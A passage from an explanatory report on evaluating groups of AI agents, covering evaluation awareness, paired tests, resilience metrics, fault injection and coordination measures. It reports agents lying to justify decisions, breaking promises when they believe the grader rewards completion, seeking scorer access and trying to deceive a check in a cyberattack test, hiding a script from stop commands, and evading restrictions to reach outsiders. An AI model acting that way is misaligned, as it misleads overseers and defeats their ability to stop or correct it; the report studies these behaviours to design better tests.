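The tester also needs to know that the test-like appearance caused the difference, because changing the appearance alters many small details, any of which could affect the rate by itself. The tester can check for this with a third version that swaps one set of realistic names for another. If this swap also moves the rate by several points, the 7-point gap is poor evidence that the agents were responding to signs of a test.

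Peers are harder to hold fixed because they react. The tester can replace 29 of the 30 agents with scripts that always wait for approval, or always push ahead, and watch what the remaining agent does. This isolates the effect of peers on one agent. The tester can then run all 30 real agents together to see what happens when they all respond to one another. Pierucci and colleagues recommend separately varying other features of the interaction, including whose output each agent can see, whether agents act in turn or simultaneously, and what they remember. If a group pattern persists when one of these features changes, that feature probably isn't its cause.

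### An excuse that disappeared with its motive

Taraz and colleagues ran paired tests on agents that had to staff two projects for a simulated company. Each agent acted for one employee and could read that employee's private messages. Two data scientists had confided that they would not work with a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment. One of them had to join his project, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons.

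The researchers varied only the passage on confidentiality in the agents' instructions. With no such passage, 71% of the data scientists' agents revealed that Bob was the obstacle. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29%, and a stronger, more specific instruction reduced it to 1%. Each figure covers 140 agents in only 70 runs, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

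Among 100 agents with the strong instruction, 30 made false claims to justify avoiding Bob's project, and another 34 misled people by presenting a true but minor consideration as the real reason. A tester who counted only leaks would have missed this deception and recorded a near-perfect result. When a change in context improves performance on one requirement, the tester should check all the others.

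A second comparison showed that an agent was using a scheduling clash as an excuse. A colleague asked one data scientist for a favour at 4 pm, when Bob wanted to meet. Her agent cited the clash as a reason to refuse Bob's project in 28 of 70 runs. The researchers then removed her wish to avoid Bob and left the favour and Bob's calendar unchanged. She ended up working with Bob in all 62 runs of this version, and in 58 of them her agent declined the colleague's 4 pm slot or asked to move it. This showed more clearly than any single transcript could have that the appointment was movable.

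### Can models tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding work, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model tested from each of three companies beat its predecessors, so models released since then may well do better.

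These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. The results also depend on the choice of examples. Every model judged real conversations written by Claude models to be more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a careless choice can make one model look more perceptive than another.

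Models seldom say when they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models using a probe, a simple formula that sorts inputs using the numbers a model computes as it reads. In every model, the probe could separate test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no hint that the model suspected a test. The probe's readings also didn't predict which answers would contain a hint, and for most of the models the correlation was no better than with a random formula. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested, although the probe may partly be detecting the style of test questions.

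Other models' outputs mention being tested far more often. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the company's published report on testing the model), in which stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

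### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Its review of earlier work cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. But a crudely harmful request may both look like a test and deserve a refusal, so this link doesn't prove that awareness caused the refusals.

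Stronger evidence comes from steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal numbers as it runs and leave the request unchanged. Several teams have shifted safety-related behaviour this way, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues list Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 among the sources for this. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that what reasoning models say about being tested has little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

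The effect probably depends on the model and the test, so a company can't apply a published figure to its own agents. A paired test is useful because it measures the difference in behaviour directly, whether or not the agents mention a test.

### The check that did not exist

Agents also respond to what they think their grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied the paired method to such beliefs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The copy that believed the grader rewarded completion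 broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time.

With a version from earlier in training, the rates were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader seems to have grown during training. None of these versions had received safety training, and the released model may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, on training meant to improve a model's conduct. The benefits of this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

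An AI system's belief about how it will be scored can affect its behaviour even if the belief is false. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' task was to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. METR found that within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking in. They didn't rely on this shortcut, because a published paper about the test had led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

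The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist, and the attack grew out of that work. An AI-run analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it. METR did not check these classifications in detail. Some of the agents might have attacked anyway, because 89 of the 100 also sought solutions or other agents' records.

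Expecting a check led the agents to cheat more elaborately, at least on tasks they thought impossible. So a tester should find out what agents can read about the scoring, search their messages for theories about it, and run paired tests that differ only in how the scoring is described.

### One suspicious agent among thirty

A test that fools one agent may not fool a group. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of recognising the test, the chance that at least one of 30 does is

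$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

compared with 23% in a group of five. Agents that share a model may instead all notice the same clue or all miss it. But one is enough if it tells the others. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) makes this point about knowledge of tools, which passes directly from agent to agent because one agent's output becomes another's input.

The false belief about OpenAI's scorer spread when the agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and told it that the scorer was strict about how agents got their flags. According to METR, the newcomer later directed work by hundreds of agents. The belief was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could report back on what had happened. Some agents left scripts to send details of the scoring to the board after their runs ended.

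Memory can carry suspicion between runs in the same way. If one maintenance agent writes "this repository looks staged" in a file that survives the run, the next group starts suspicious. Wiping all memory prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because agents in real use will remember things. The tester can use wiped runs to estimate failure rates and a separate series with memory to see whether those rates drift.

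The spread of suspicion is also easy to test. In half the runs, the tester posts a message on the board in which one agent says it suspects a test. In the other half, the tester posts an equally long message about something dull. The tester then counts how many agents repeat the suspicion and checks whether violations fall. Suspicion may also make the agents work less well. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports a related experiment on agents that chose chess moves together, in which warning them about a nonexistent saboteur cut their typical final advantage from about two pawns to half a pawn.

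### What can a tester do about it?

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model that wrote the earlier messages still affected how real the conversation looked, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. Because of this bias, they advise using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test.

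The maintenance company can do that if it has run a pilot, by restoring a saved week of its own agents' work and letting the group continue from there. The test becomes less convincing as the agents depart from the original week, because the tester has to invent the engineers' and customers' replies. Realism also conflicts with containment, as the download service showed, and models that are better at spotting tests will need more realistic ones.

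Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted during tests as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the model to do it. A tester who adjusts an ordinary model this way, which is called steering, can't be sure that the change removed only the awareness of being tested. Strong steering can also damage a model, and some settings made one of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied return empty answers. A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't steer it, but it can ask the developer for results.

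Reading the agents' reasoning takes less work, but the reasoning may change while the behaviour doesn't. When Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf, the number of agents making false claims fell only from 30 in 100 to 28. But just 12 of those 28 acknowledged in their reasoning beforehand that the claim was false, compared with 21 of the original 30, so a monitor that looked for admitted lies would have reported a large improvement.

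Data from real use avoids the problem of making a test look real. But any harm is real, and deployed agents may still believe they are being tested. The tester also can't repeat the same week with one thing changed, and serious failures may be too rare to count. If a group of agents fails in 9% of weeks in sandbox tests, a ten-week pilot without a failure is only weak evidence that its real rate is lower, because a group with a 9% rate would get through ten weeks without a failure 39% of the time.

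## Measuring resilience

The company can learn from a failure rate how often its agents break a requirement, but not what happens afterwards. Sooner or later a server will crash, somebody will post a false warning, or one of the 30 agents will stop working halfway through a job. Resilience is how well the group copes when this happens, and it has three parts:

- Robustness is how much of its function the group keeps when the shock comes.
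- Recovery is how quickly and how fully the group regains the rest.
- Adaptation is a lasting change in how the group works that helps it with later shocks.

Suppose the message board goes down for two hours. A robust group barely slows, because its agents can see in the repository who is working on what. A less robust group stops, then recovers when its agents start leaving notes in the repository. If they keep leaving notes after the board returns, the group has adapted, and another outage should do less harm. The tester can check this only by causing a second outage. A fair test compares the group with one of the same age that has never had an outage, because agents may have got better at their jobs in the meantime.

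### Why one score is not enough

A common measure divides the work a group does after a shock by the work it would normally have done:

$$R(T) = \frac{\int_0^T P_{\text{actual}}(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T P_{\text{normal}}(t)\,dt}$$

Here $P$ is performance, such as jobs per hour, and $T$ is the length of the window after the shock. On a graph, the score is the area under the actual performance curve divided by the area under the normal one. A score of 1 means the group lost no performance over the window.

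Suppose two groups each normally do 100 jobs an hour, and both lose a database server. Group A falls to 40 jobs an hour, climbs steadily to 90 over five hours and stays there. Group B falls to 70 and stays there. In the first five hours, group A averages 65 jobs an hour and completes 325 of the usual 500. In the next five it completes 450, for a total of 775 of the usual 1,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
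|---|---|---|
| Drop at the moment of the shock | 60% | 30% |
| Time until performance stops rising | 5 hours | It never rises |
| Lasting loss | 10% | 30% |
| Score over five hours | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Score over ten hours | 0.775 | 0.70 |

Group B wins over five hours, group A wins over ten, and they tie at six and a quarter, so the result depends on the window measured. The tester should therefore fix the window before the first run and report the depth of the drop, the recovery time and the lasting loss separately. If the company has an urgent security hole to close, it may prefer group B, which does 70 jobs in the first hour, compared with 45 for group A. Over a month, group A's smaller lasting loss matters far more.

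Agents do fewer jobs on a quiet night, so a tester who assumes a constant normal curve of 100 would mistake the drop for damage. It is better to start two runs from the same saved state, disturb only one, and use the other as the normal curve.

Jobs per hour also don't measure safety. A group could keep up its speed after a shock by no longer waiting for an engineer's approval, and would get a perfect score despite breaking requirement 1. The tester should therefore track every requirement before, during and after the shock. Averages across runs can also hide complete collapses. If 18 of 20 runs lose nothing and two collapse completely, the average score is 0.90, the same as if every run had lost a tenth.

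### Six ways to disturb the group

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a research agenda that contains no measurements, calls for testing AI agents by injecting conflicting goals, hostile inputs and tool failures. The table lists six perturbations for the maintenance agents.

| Perturbation | What the tester does | What to measure |
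|---|---|---|
| Crash | Kills three agents in the middle of their jobs | Time until other agents take over the jobs |
| Partial failure | Leaves an agent able to claim jobs and post updates but unable to save its work | Whether anyone notices, and how long its jobs wait |
| False information | Posts that a faulty library version is safe | How many agents act on it before one checks |
| Overload | Releases 500 jobs at once | Whether the agents share the servers or jam them |
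| Loss of a channel | Switches off the message board for two hours | Duplicated jobs and conflicting changes |
| Hostile member | Instructs one agent to get a harmful change accepted | Whether the change enters the common code |

The tester should vary the number of agents disturbed, perhaps one, then three, then ten, because a group may tolerate a few faults and then fail abruptly. Which agents are disturbed also matters. If the tester kills three of the 30 agents at random, the informal reviewer whose approval the others wait for will be among them only 10% of the time, so some runs should target the reviewer deliberately.

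Making an agent faulty is harder than shutting it down. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests two methods. One rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes mistakes its peers will find hard to spot. The other alters the agent's messages on their way to the other agents. Altering messages gives the tester exact control over the errors, which Huang and colleagues by default put into a fifth of the lines of every message. An agent with rewritten instructions is more realistic but may not follow them. GPT-3.5 agents sometimes made no mistakes, or lost track of the instruction as their conversations grew longer. With the stronger GPT-4o, rewriting instructions did more damage than altering messages, lowering performance by 18.2% compared with 11.3%. Testers should therefore check the logs to confirm that the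 agent made the intended mistakes before concluding that the group is resilient to them.

### The trouble with half-broken robots

Swarm robotics has a longer record of injecting faults, but it also began with unproven optimism. In 2006, Winfield and Nembrini complained in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers frequently assert that swarms are robust but less often support the claim with analysis. Bjerknes and Winfield then tested the claim in *On fault tolerance and scalability of swarm robotic systems*, using a mathematical model and real robots. They deliberately made some robots fail in a swarm that had to travel together towards a beacon, a movement that emerges from how the robots interact.

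If a robot fails completely, the others can take over its work. Engineers call such a swarm a $k$-out-of-$N$ system because it works as long as at least $k$ of its $N$ robots do. Adding robots makes it more reliable. But a partly failed robot can hinder the others. For example, a robot whose wheels have stopped but whose signals still work can hold back neighbours that are trying to stay near it. Bjerknes and Winfield found that, with the worst kind of partial failure, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew. Millard (2016) concludes that adding robots can't solve this problem and that a swarm needs an active way of dealing with failed members. He developed a method for robots to detect faults in one another.

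The maintenance agents have the same weakness. A crashed agent goes silent, and the others can take its job. A half-broken agent keeps posting "working on it", so nobody does. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of failing in this way during a run, and one such agent is enough to leave a security hole open. The chance that it happens to at least one of $N$ agents is

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

or 10% for 10 agents, 26% for 30 and 45% for 60. If the same agents crashed instead, and the group could manage with any 20 of its 30, the chance of losing too many would be practically zero. A simple repair is to let an agent's claim on a job expire after ten minutes unless it has saved some work, which also helps the group to meet the 15-minute limit in requirement 5.

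Other studies support the k-out-of-N view for cases where failed members stop working without disrupting the rest. In a simulation in *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026), agents divide an area among themselves, and a failed agent stops for good. The failure rate rose with group size, but at the lower of two sets of rates, groups of 1,000 kept outperforming a single agent, while small groups eventually fell behind. The single agent had an advantage in this comparison because in the model it could never fail. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) reports simulations in which several of 65 robots failed permanently, sometimes including the one that coordinated the rest. The remaining robots reorganised and returned to a low error in every trial.

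Researchers can calculate how many faults some swarms can tolerate. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes how Kouvaros and Lomuscio combined fault injection with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, to find the ratio of faulty to working robots that a swarm can tolerate. Their method relies on robots that follow explicit rules. Language-model agents don't, so testers have to find the limit by adding more faulty agents with each set of runs.

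### Faulty agents in groups of language models

The study by Huang and colleagues is the best-known test of faulty AI agents, but it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were old by 2026, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest. They put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems and measured performance on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents communicate as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent oversees others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the overseer, which sees several agents' versions of an answer and can reject one that differs from the rest.

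This ranking is based on only two systems of each kind. The systems also differed in size, which matters because one faulty agent is half of a two-agent system but only a fifth of a five-agent one. The figures are less reliable than the ranking, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems and doesn't explain why these differ from 5.5%.

Faults did the most damage in programming (22.6%) and the least in translation (4.7%), a concern for agents that maintain code. Code that ran but did the wrong thing was more harmful than code with obvious mistakes. Obvious mistakes sometimes improved the result, because another agent asked for a correction and the first agent then repaired older errors too. In all six systems, agents could overlook a bug if a comment beside it marked it as already fixed. A tester who plants only obvious mistakes will therefore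 overestimate a group's resilience.

One linear system solved 76.2% of the programming problems normally and 43.3% when one agent was rewritten to be faulty. When Huang and colleagues told all the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that reviewed every message, the score rose to 75.0%, which recovered 96% of the loss. They did not test a faulty inspector. In a separate comparison, faults in agents that hand out work did more damage than faults in agents that carry it out, so a faulty inspector may do the most damage.

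*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks how an error spreads between agents. It plants one traceable false statement in the instructions of the agent that starts the work, then records $S(t)$, the share of agents that have adopted the statement after $t$ messages. In chains of agents, the share rises in steps as each one passes its work on. Repeated exposure makes adoption more likely. If an agent has a 5% chance of adopting the statement from any one other agent, and these chances are independent, it has about a 40% chance of adopting it from at least one of ten. The maintenance company can copy the method by inventing a version number that exists nowhere else and searching the logs for it. The curve of $S(t)$ shows how long an engineer has to correct a false statement before most of the group adopts it.

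Dochkina also tested resilience in groups of 32 agents by removing a random agent, removing a well-connected one, or replacing the model behind a quarter of the agents. Each time, the quality of the work recovered within one iteration. But in the same series of experiments, groups of 8 and 64 scored almost the same (0.954 and 0.949), so losing one agent from 32 should hardly matter. Each iteration was also a new task, so the agents had little half-finished work to recover.

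She also gives each protocol a resilience index: 0.829 for sequential, 0.774 for central coordination, and just under 0.6 for both broadcast and full autonomy. She doesn't state a formula for the index. Its values closely follow the protocols' ordinary quality scores, so it may partly measure how well the groups worked before anything went wrong.

### Do errors really grow seventeenfold?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The paper reports a much-quoted figure of 17.2 times for how much independent agents, whose outputs a program merely joins together, amplify errors. Groups with a central coordinator amplify them 4.4 times.

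This cannot mean 17 times as many failures, given the success rates in the same paper. The last column is calculated from those rates.

| Architecture | Reported error amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised (agents debate as equals) | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
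| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid (coordinator plus some peer contact) | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the other groups failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the groups' failure rates at 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, slightly higher than their average success rates imply. The figure of 17.2 instead measures the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the text the agents produced. This is puzzling because the paper also reports a coordination failure rate of zero for independent agents. Once they accounted for other features of the groups, error amplification on its own no longer predicted success.

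A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason not to read 17.2 as a ratio of failures. Suppose $n$ agents work on separate parts of a task, each errs independently with probability $p$, and one error spoils the whole result. The group's chance of failure, divided by a single agent's, is

$$A = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n$$

A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, and Kim and colleagues never used more than nine.

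The same reasoning shows how much checking helps. With 30 agents and a 2% error rate, $A$ is 22.7, so the group fails 45% of the time. If a reviewer catches three-quarters of the errors, each agent's effective error rate falls to 0.5%, $A$ falls to 7.0, and the group fails 14% of the time. Kim and colleagues found a smaller benefit in practice. Groups whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The company can test its own reviewer by planting 40 known errors in the agents' changes and counting how many the reviewer catches.

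### When the agents cause the overload

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, described earlier, the agents caused the overload themselves. Each had a sensible reason to keep requesting slots, since the others were doing so, but their combined requests made the system nearly useless.

To find out early whether agents make congestion worse, a tester could halve the capacity of the test servers for ten minutes and record how many requests the agents send. If they send requests less often, the queue should clear when capacity returns, but if they send them more often, it may persist. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says that its success depends on their instructions, their motives and how readily the model cooperates. A fixed limit on requests per agent is more dependable because it works whether or not the agents agree to it.

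### Believing the right colleague

Anthropic tested resistance to false information by giving one agent four scripted scouts as its only source of knowledge about an invented world. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions per episode, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a set rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, but it had no warning that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

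The agents had the opposite problem in the earlier hidden-profile experiment, where four agents chose between options such as job candidates. Each agent held facts that the others needed to believe, and groups of every model except Mythos 5 usually chose wrongly. A group does badly on this task if it distrusts what only one agent reports. Anthropic points out that simply making agents more sceptical would improve their results with the lying scout but worsen them on the hidden profile.

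The maintenance company should therefore test how the group responds to both true and false warnings. In half the runs, an agent truthfully reports that a library update broke the payment system. In the other half, a hostile agent makes the same report about a harmless update. The tester records how often the group heeds the true warnings and how often it rejects the false ones. A group that heeds every warning gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

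This test also exposes a drawback of requirement 3, which blocks any change with an unanswered report against it. A hostile agent could freeze the repository by filing false reports, so the tester should measure how long each one delays a good change. If the delay is several hours, the company needs either faster tests or the limit on open reports suggested earlier.

### Will the group stop when told?

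A harmful pattern can be as resilient as a useful one. After OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board, for instance, they were soon using another. The abilities that help a group recover from a crash, such as taking over jobs and finding new channels, can also help it withstand an engineer's attempt to stop it.

An agent that an engineer has switched off may look the same to other agents as one that has crashed. If the engineer stopped it because its job was dangerous, a resilient group will take over the job and finish it. A stop order therefore has to cancel the job as well as halt the agent. Xing and Lin propose interrupt signals that override the agents' autonomy, and recovery agents that detect and repair coordination failures. A company that installs both should check that the recovery agents don't treat an interrupt as something to repair.

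The tester can issue stop orders at random moments, without warning, and measure four things:

- the time between the order and the last action by any agent
- the number of changes the agents make after the order
- any programs they leave running
- any attempt to resume the work, get round the order or persuade another agent to continue

At 100 jobs an hour, a group that takes six minutes to stop will finish about ten more jobs. Programs that the agents leave running are easy to miss. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, agents wrote scripts that killed their rivals' programs in a loop. One Opus 4.8 agent planned to give its script a random name so that a command for stopping programs by name would miss it. That script would have kept running after the agent was halted. The tester should check for leftover programs by comparing the machines with a record made before the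 run, rather than by asking the agents.

There is little direct evidence on how reliably groups of agents stop. The closest case is Emergence AI's September experiment, where the Claude agents kept trying to reach outsiders through four rounds of restrictions. Even if a group obeyed all 30 stop orders in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. The company should also rehearse a stop that doesn't need the agents' cooperation, by cutting their network access and permissions from outside.

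Stopping a pattern once doesn't show that it has gone. Suppose that in 12 of 20 week-long runs, two agents start approving each other's changes without checking them. The tester replaces both agents in those 12 runs and continues them for at least another week, because a pattern that took days to form may take days to return. If it returns in 11 of the 12, replacing the agents achieved almost nothing. If it returns in two, the replacement probably helped.

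The tester can also find out where the pattern comes from by wiping the memories and the message board in half of these runs. If the pattern returns only in the runs that kept the old messages, it probably spreads through them, and cleaning them up may be enough. If it returns in the wiped runs too, the cause is more likely to be the model, the instructions or the incentives, and the company will have to change one of those.

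### Can a tester see a collapse coming?

Some systems recover from small shocks more and more slowly as they approach a collapse. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this as a warning sign, and a queue of jobs shows why it happens. If jobs arrive at a rate $a$ and the group can complete them at a higher rate $c$, a backlog of $B$ jobs takes

$$t = \frac{B}{c-a}$$

to clear. Say that 100 maintenance jobs arrive every hour and the group can handle 120. After a brief outage leaves a backlog of 40 jobs, it needs two hours to catch up. Now suppose that the agents rely more and more on their informal reviewer, which gradually lowers the group's capacity. At 110 jobs an hour, the same backlog takes four hours to clear, and at 102 it takes 20. At 100 it never clears. In normal conditions, the group completes 100 jobs an hour throughout, so the company's usual figures look healthy until the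 end.

The tester can watch for this by causing the same small, harmless shock every week, such as pausing one agent for ten minutes, and timing the recovery. Acting early can help when faults develop gradually. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that dealing with robots' faults before they hindered a swarm worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost every case tested. But a worn part in one robot is easier to identify than a harmful pattern of behaviour across a group. The experiments on language-model agents described above measured recovery after a shock but did not test whether slow recovery predicts a later collapse.

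False alarms are likely because collapses are rare. Suppose the group is heading for a collapse in 2% of weeks, the weekly check detects 80% of these, and it also raises an alarm in 10% of healthy weeks, perhaps because the jobs were harder. In 1,000 weeks, the check will raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in seven will be correct. The company would get about six alarms a year. It could respond to each by giving the agents fewer jobs for a day and having an engineer look for the bottleneck, but it could not shut the group down every time.

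The check would also miss four of the 20 real cases, and that figure covers only collapses that build up gradually. An error shared by all 30 agents, or a hostile agent that has behaved well until then, can break ten services in an hour after months of quick recoveries. Pausing a random agent shows very little about what would happen if the reviewer failed, so some of the weekly shocks should target the reviewer. A fast recovery is therefore no reason to remove the limits on what the agents can damage.

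## Measuring whether agents are coordinating

Suppose two maintenance agents repeatedly postpone risky updates on the same days. They may have agreed to do so on the message board, or each may have read the release calendar and drawn the same conclusion. Only the agreement counts as coordination, because coordination requires agents to influence one another. The distinction affects the remedy, since changing what agents can post might end an agreement but would not affect agents that each follow the calendar.

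Agents can act alike without any contact, as the identical branch names in Anthropic's trial showed. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) traces this to agents reasoning in similar ways about the same history. Agents that each choose at random stay independent, even if they use the same probabilities. A tester who sees two agents acting alike therefore has to work out how much of the similarity would occur without coordination.

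### Measuring dependence in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain something is before anyone observes it. If an action $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a reviewer approves 99% of changes, each decision has an entropy of only 0.08 bits because it is easy to predict.

Mutual information measures how much one observation reduces uncertainty about another:

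$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the two together. It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Unlike ordinary correlation, which looks for a straight-line relationship, it picks up any kind of dependence between the two.

But mutual information doesn't show where the dependence comes from. Suppose a release is near on half of all days, and each agent separately postpones updates on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. The two agents then make the same choice on 82% of days, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits, although neither affects the other. If the tester measures the days near a release and the remaining days separately, the mutual information is zero in both groups. This is conditional mutual information, written $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, where $Z$ is the shared cause. It removes the effect only of shared causes that the tester has thought of and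 recorded.

### What two agents reveal together

Comparing agents two at a time can also miss cases where an outcome depends on a combination of actions. Two examples with random bits show the extremes. In one, a coin toss decides an outcome and both agents copy it. In the other, each agent tosses its own coin and the outcome is the exclusive-or of the results, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A setting that either agent can flip works this way, since it ends up changed only if exactly one of them flips it.

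| Information, in bits | Both agents copy the outcome | Outcome is the exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone, about the outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 alone, about the outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Both together, about the outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Between the two agents' actions | 1 | 0 |

When both agents copy the outcome, their information is redundant, because either one is enough to know the result. In the exclusive-or case it is synergistic, because the result can be known from both agents together but not even partly from one alone. Their actions are uncorrelated, so a check for correlation between agents would find nothing.

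A method called partial information decomposition splits what two agents reveal about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Redundancy} + \text{Unique}_1 + \text{Unique}_2 + \text{Synergy}$$

Unique information is what only one of the agents reveals. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would make claims of emergence easier to check, but it is a poor filter for safety testing. If 30 agents copy one another's bad habit, the information is almost purely redundant, so the behaviour would be filtered out even though it is still a problem for the company.

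Synergy also doesn't prove that agents influence each other. The two agents in the exclusive-or case tossed their coins separately, and the synergy came entirely from the way the setting works.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) is the most developed attempt to apply these measures to language-model agents. In its experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

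Agents that all behave alike do badly in this game. If the hidden number is 255 and all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If all ten then guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. Agents that react identically can alternate between the two forever. To win, some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl's analysis has five steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. Each cell records how far the agent's guess was from an equal share of the hidden number, reduced to "high" or "low". The group's total error in round $t$ is $V_t$.
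2. Measure time-delayed mutual information, which is how much the state in one round reveals about the next.
3. Apply the practical criterion. This takes what the group's error reveals about its own next value, and subtracts what each agent $k$ reveals about that value alone:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

4. Apply the emergence-capacity criterion. For each pair of agents, calculate the synergy in what their current guesses reveal about the pair's next guesses, then take the median over all pairs.
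5. Shuffle the table many times, recalculate the scores each time, and compare them with the real ones.

Suppose the group's error contains 0.8 bits of information about its next value. If each of the ten agents provides 0.05 bits, the practical criterion gives $S = 0.3$, so the group's behaviour contains information beyond the sum of what the individual agents provide. If all ten provide the same 0.1 bits, the formula subtracts that information ten times and gives $S = -0.2$. A negative score is inconclusive because redundancy may be hiding synergy.

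There are two kinds of shuffle. The first swaps guesses among agents within each round, which leaves the group's total unchanged but breaks identity, since "agent 3" is now a different agent every round. The second rearranges the rounds, which breaks alignment in time. If the real score is higher than nearly all the scores from one kind of shuffle, it depends on whatever that shuffle destroyed.

### What did the guessing game show?

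Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three versions of the instructions. The plain version gave the rules and advised the agents to keep halving the range. The persona version also gave each agent an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third version added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

| Instruction | Practical criterion above its baseline? | Groups with significant pairwise synergy | Do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? |
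|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes (p < 0.001) | 37% | No |
| Persona | Yes (p < 0.001) | 44% | No |
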